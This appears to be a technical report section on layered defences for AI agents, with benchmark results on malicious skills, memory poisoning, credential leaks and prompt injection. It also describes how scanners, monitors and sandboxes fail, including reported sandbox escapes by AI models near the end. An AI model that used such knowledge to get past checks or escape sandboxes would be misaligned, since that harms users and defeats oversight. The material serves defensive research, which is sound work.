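Someone who tested each layer separately would measure a 10% miss rate in both cases, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart. A fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only about one more attack in 10,000. One that also missed 10% of attacks but didn't share the weakness would reduce the number of attacks that get through from 501 to about 50.

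Real layers may share only some of their failures. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If both miss 10% and ρ is zero, 1% of attacks get through. If ρ is 0.3, the figure is 3.7%. The second layer is still worth having, since the first alone would let through 10%, but it does much less than the multiplication suggests.

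### One host, one model, one user

When an agent runs on a personal computer, the sandbox, the broker and the vault usually run there too. Malware that gains administrator rights on that computer can switch off the sandbox, read the broker's memory and copy the vault's key.

Layers can also fail together because they rely on language models. ClawHub's two scanners both use models, and Trail of Bits got past both with the same padded file. The agent that loads a skill uses a model too, so text that makes a scanner classify a harmful step as routine setup may also mislead the agent.

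Some protections for OpenClaw depend on the model they are meant to restrain. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety rules written as a skill work only if the model follows them, and that an attacker can tell the agent to remove them. Checks in a plugin work whether or not the model follows instructions, but they run inside OpenClaw and catch only the dangers their developers foresaw. The design therefore adds a "watcher", a separate agent that monitors the first one and can stop it. The watcher is more independent, but the same text might still fool both agents if they used the same model.

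The user is often the most important shared cause of failure. ClawHavoc's Mac victims chose the skill, ran the command and typed a password, which took the attack past the marketplace, any sandbox around the agent, and the keychain. Similarly, a marketplace warning, a request for network access and a request to approve a payment all fail as layers of defence if the user approves everything.

Layers can fail together even if they share no component. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, probably because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Language models behave similarly. In a study of programs by twelve models, combining five programs by majority vote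 improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Measuring whether two checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether checks that approve or block an agent's actions fail independently. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The five checks were a list of 174 text patterns and four language models that judged each action.

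| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The combination of patterns and a model performed close to what independent failures would predict. Adding a second model only halved the first model's misses, though it would have cut them by about 90% if the two had failed independently. Choosing models from different companies made little difference.

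Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Two models together were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the patterns combined with one model were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if a check sent it to a human for review, which is the right way to count for a user who approves everything. One of the models sent 47 of the 560 cases for review, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't.

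Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, the list's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed, so the stack was no better.

Yang found no sign that the patterns and the models in mixed pairs failed together, but had too little data to establish that they failed independently. On another research team's set of risky commands, the mixed pairs were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

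Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the model to catch it. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection covering cloud services and other areas they weren't written for.

Other kinds of layers have the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a chat model and found that they were not independent, so estimates based on each safeguard's separate results overstated the protection from the whole stack. In *Runaway Reaction* (2026), three skill scanners each passed between 91% and 100% of skills that were harmful only in combination, so running all three would have helped very little.

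### SafeClawArena

SafeClawArena is a benchmark that tests complete agents. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* introduced it in June 2026. Its 406 tasks fall into four groups:

- 100 tasks with malicious skills, some of which include a plugin or a script
- 60 tasks that plant something harmful in the agent's memory or settings
- 146 tasks in which credentials may leak through messages, logs or other outputs
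- 100 tasks with a prompt injection in a document that the user asks the agent to read

Each task ran in a new container that held fake credentials with unique random markers. A program searched nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages and log, for the markers. For the memory tasks, the program checked whether a planted instruction survived and changed the agent's later behaviour. For the injections, it checked whether the agent followed the document's instructions instead of the user's.

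The researchers tested five models on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw. In this test, NemoClaw added only separate user accounts for the Gateway and the tools. SeClaw is a variant of OpenClaw with extra security features, including a Docker sandbox, audits of skills and memory, and checks on what the agent reads and sends. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
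|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

SeClaw's hardening greatly reduced the total number of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 but barely changed it for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus, successful attacks through skills fell from 54 to 18, but those in the other three groups rose from 35 to 67. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a similar pattern, with successful skill attacks falling by about half while the success rate of prompt injections rose from 58% to 71%.

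### Gains from removing features

Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, because plugins bypass the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Another six attacks tried to change settings that SeClaw doesn't have. These 26 attacks failed because SeClaw lacks the features they exploit, so its users can't use those features either.

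On average, 217 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 142 on SeClaw. Of the about 75 attacks that SeClaw prevented, 20 were plugin attacks and up to six were attacks on settings that SeClaw lacks, so removing features accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement.

The share varies greatly between models. Excluding the 20 plugin tasks, successful attacks still fell from 263 to 89 with GPT-5.4, but only from 217 to 212 with Gemini 3 Flash. They rose from 184 to 202 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 69 to 85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the rest of SeClaw's changes made agents using those two models more vulnerable overall on this test.

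The researchers also estimated the effect of each of SeClaw's active defences. They compared OpenClaw and SeClaw on the attacks that defence was supposed to stop, averaging the results over the five models.

| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it should stop | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a skill may do | Harmful instructions in skills | −28 points |
| Separating the contexts of different tasks | Credentials carried from one task or agent to another | −14 points |
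| Searching outputs for credentials | All the credential leaks | −12 points |
| Checking that actions follow from the user's request | All the prompt injections | −9 points |
| Checking inputs with a second model | Injections in recognisable notes and instructions | −6 points |
| Auditing memory and restoring old versions | Harmful or secret text in memory | −1 point |

The memory audit was running but had almost no effect. A likely reason is that in 40 of its 50 tasks the agent wrote the harmful text itself during ordinary work. In some, the user asked the agent to save its main findings, which included a password. An audit that looks for tampering has little to find in such cases. The input check probably did poorly because many of the injections looked like normal office procedure, such as a note that a task was complete only once the reply had been sent.

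These figures are rough because SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in several ways at once, and the researchers didn't switch off one defence at a time. None of the three platforms verified skill signatures or kept credentials in a vault, so the benchmark also can't show how well a marketplace check, a sandbox and a vault work together.

### How a leak moved to another channel

The results are mixed partly because SeClaw changed how the agent sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model wrote the notification as free text and decided whether to include a credential or hide it. SeClaw replaced this with a structured tool call with a required field for the message. According to the researchers, some models then put the real credential in that field.

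The change helped GPT-5.4, which had been leaking credentials in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been hiding them there, so the change moved it from a channel it handled well to one it handled badly. This may not fully explain why Gemini's injection rate rose, since only a fifth of the injection tasks were about credentials. The rest were attempts to change a decision, an action or the action's target.

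The agent's log caused a similar problem. The Gateway hides credentials in known formats when it shows output to the user, but it logs tool calls in full. If the user later asks the agent what it did, the agent may read the log and repeat a password. SeClaw records even more of the conversation. On these tasks, where 1 means fully secure, SeClaw scored 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash did worse on SeClaw than on the other two platforms.

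Newer models have since replaced all five, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Some findings don't depend on the model. A malicious plugin can read credentials before anything reaches the model, an attacker can't change a setting that doesn't exist, and a log can store secrets in full.

Newer models may be better at detecting attacks, but an agent that follows instructions more faithfully isn't always safer. On NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a skill's malicious script in 8 of 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 declined to, although Claude resisted most other attacks much better.

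### Switching layers on and off

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested 13 defences against prompt injection in 66 arrangements, from no defence to four layers. Each arrangement faced the same tasks and the same 240 attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 80% |
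| Markers around outside text, and fewer tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| The same two layers, plus a text cleaner | 3.3% | 50% |
| A different stack of four layers | 0% | 5% |

Attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time with the markers alone and 4.2% with the tool limit alone. Combining the two worked better than those rates would suggest, with only one successful attack. Adding the cleaner raised the count to eight. The cleaner was meant to remove commands from outside text, but it sometimes also removed the markers that identified that text as external. With the markers kept in place, no attacks succeeded, which supports this explanation, although the numbers are small.

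The four-layer stack blocked every attack, mainly because it left the agent barely able to work. The agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and in 30 of the 38 failures the layers had interfered with one another. Two other models completed about half of their tasks with the same stack. Chen and colleagues then wrote new attacks for each stack, and the success rate was 8% against both the two-layer and the four-layer version, so the additional layers had made the agent less useful without making it safer against an attacker who knew about them.

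These defences work on text, but controls of other kinds can also weaken a protection. A broker that decrypts traffic makes the agent's machine trust an extra certificate authority, whose key a thief could steal. IronClaw's strict tool limits give users a reason to copy marketplace skills into the trusted folder.

A smaller experiment in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) shows how much can depend on the software around the model. The same model refused a malicious skill every time in one agent, but the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in two others. The researchers then planted a record of an earlier successful attack in the memory of the agent that had always refused, and the attack worked 35% of the time. When they added a warning label to the memory text, the agent went back to refusing every time. They chose this skill and model because the results differed so much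 between agents, so the effect will often be smaller.

### Layers that are off or misconfigured

A layer doesn't protect users unless it is switched on. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and SeClaw's Docker sandbox is optional. IronClaw 1.1.0 included a destination allowlist that wasn't yet connected.

Suppose, in another invented example, that each of three layers is off on 20% of machines and misses 10% of attacks where it is on, so each layer misses 28% of attacks overall. If the layers fail independently and users switch each one off independently of the others, about 2.2% of attacks get past all three, compared with 0.1% when all three are on everywhere. If the same 20% of users switch off all three, perhaps because a skill wouldn't work otherwise, about 20% of attacks get through.

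Testers can easily credit a layer with stopping attacks that something else stopped. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes running 94 commands that a real deployment was supposed to deny. The sandbox's tools and shell refused 57, the approval step refused 4, and the agent itself declined 5. Another 10 couldn't run in that setup, 11 ran without effect, and 2 gave no clear result. Only 5 had any effect, so a tester who looked only for damage might have credited the sandbox and the approval step with refusing the other 89, when they had refused 61.

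One of those five commands deleted a decoy file on another disk volume, outside the agent's workspace. The sandbox didn't block it or report an error, so an administrator who watched only for refusals would have missed the escape.

Large AI companies make such mistakes too. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet, and OpenAI models escaped from a test sandbox through a flaw in the proxy they used to download software packages. The paper suggests having capable models try to break out of the sandboxes that companies actually use, which would test how those sandboxes are configured as well as how they are designed.
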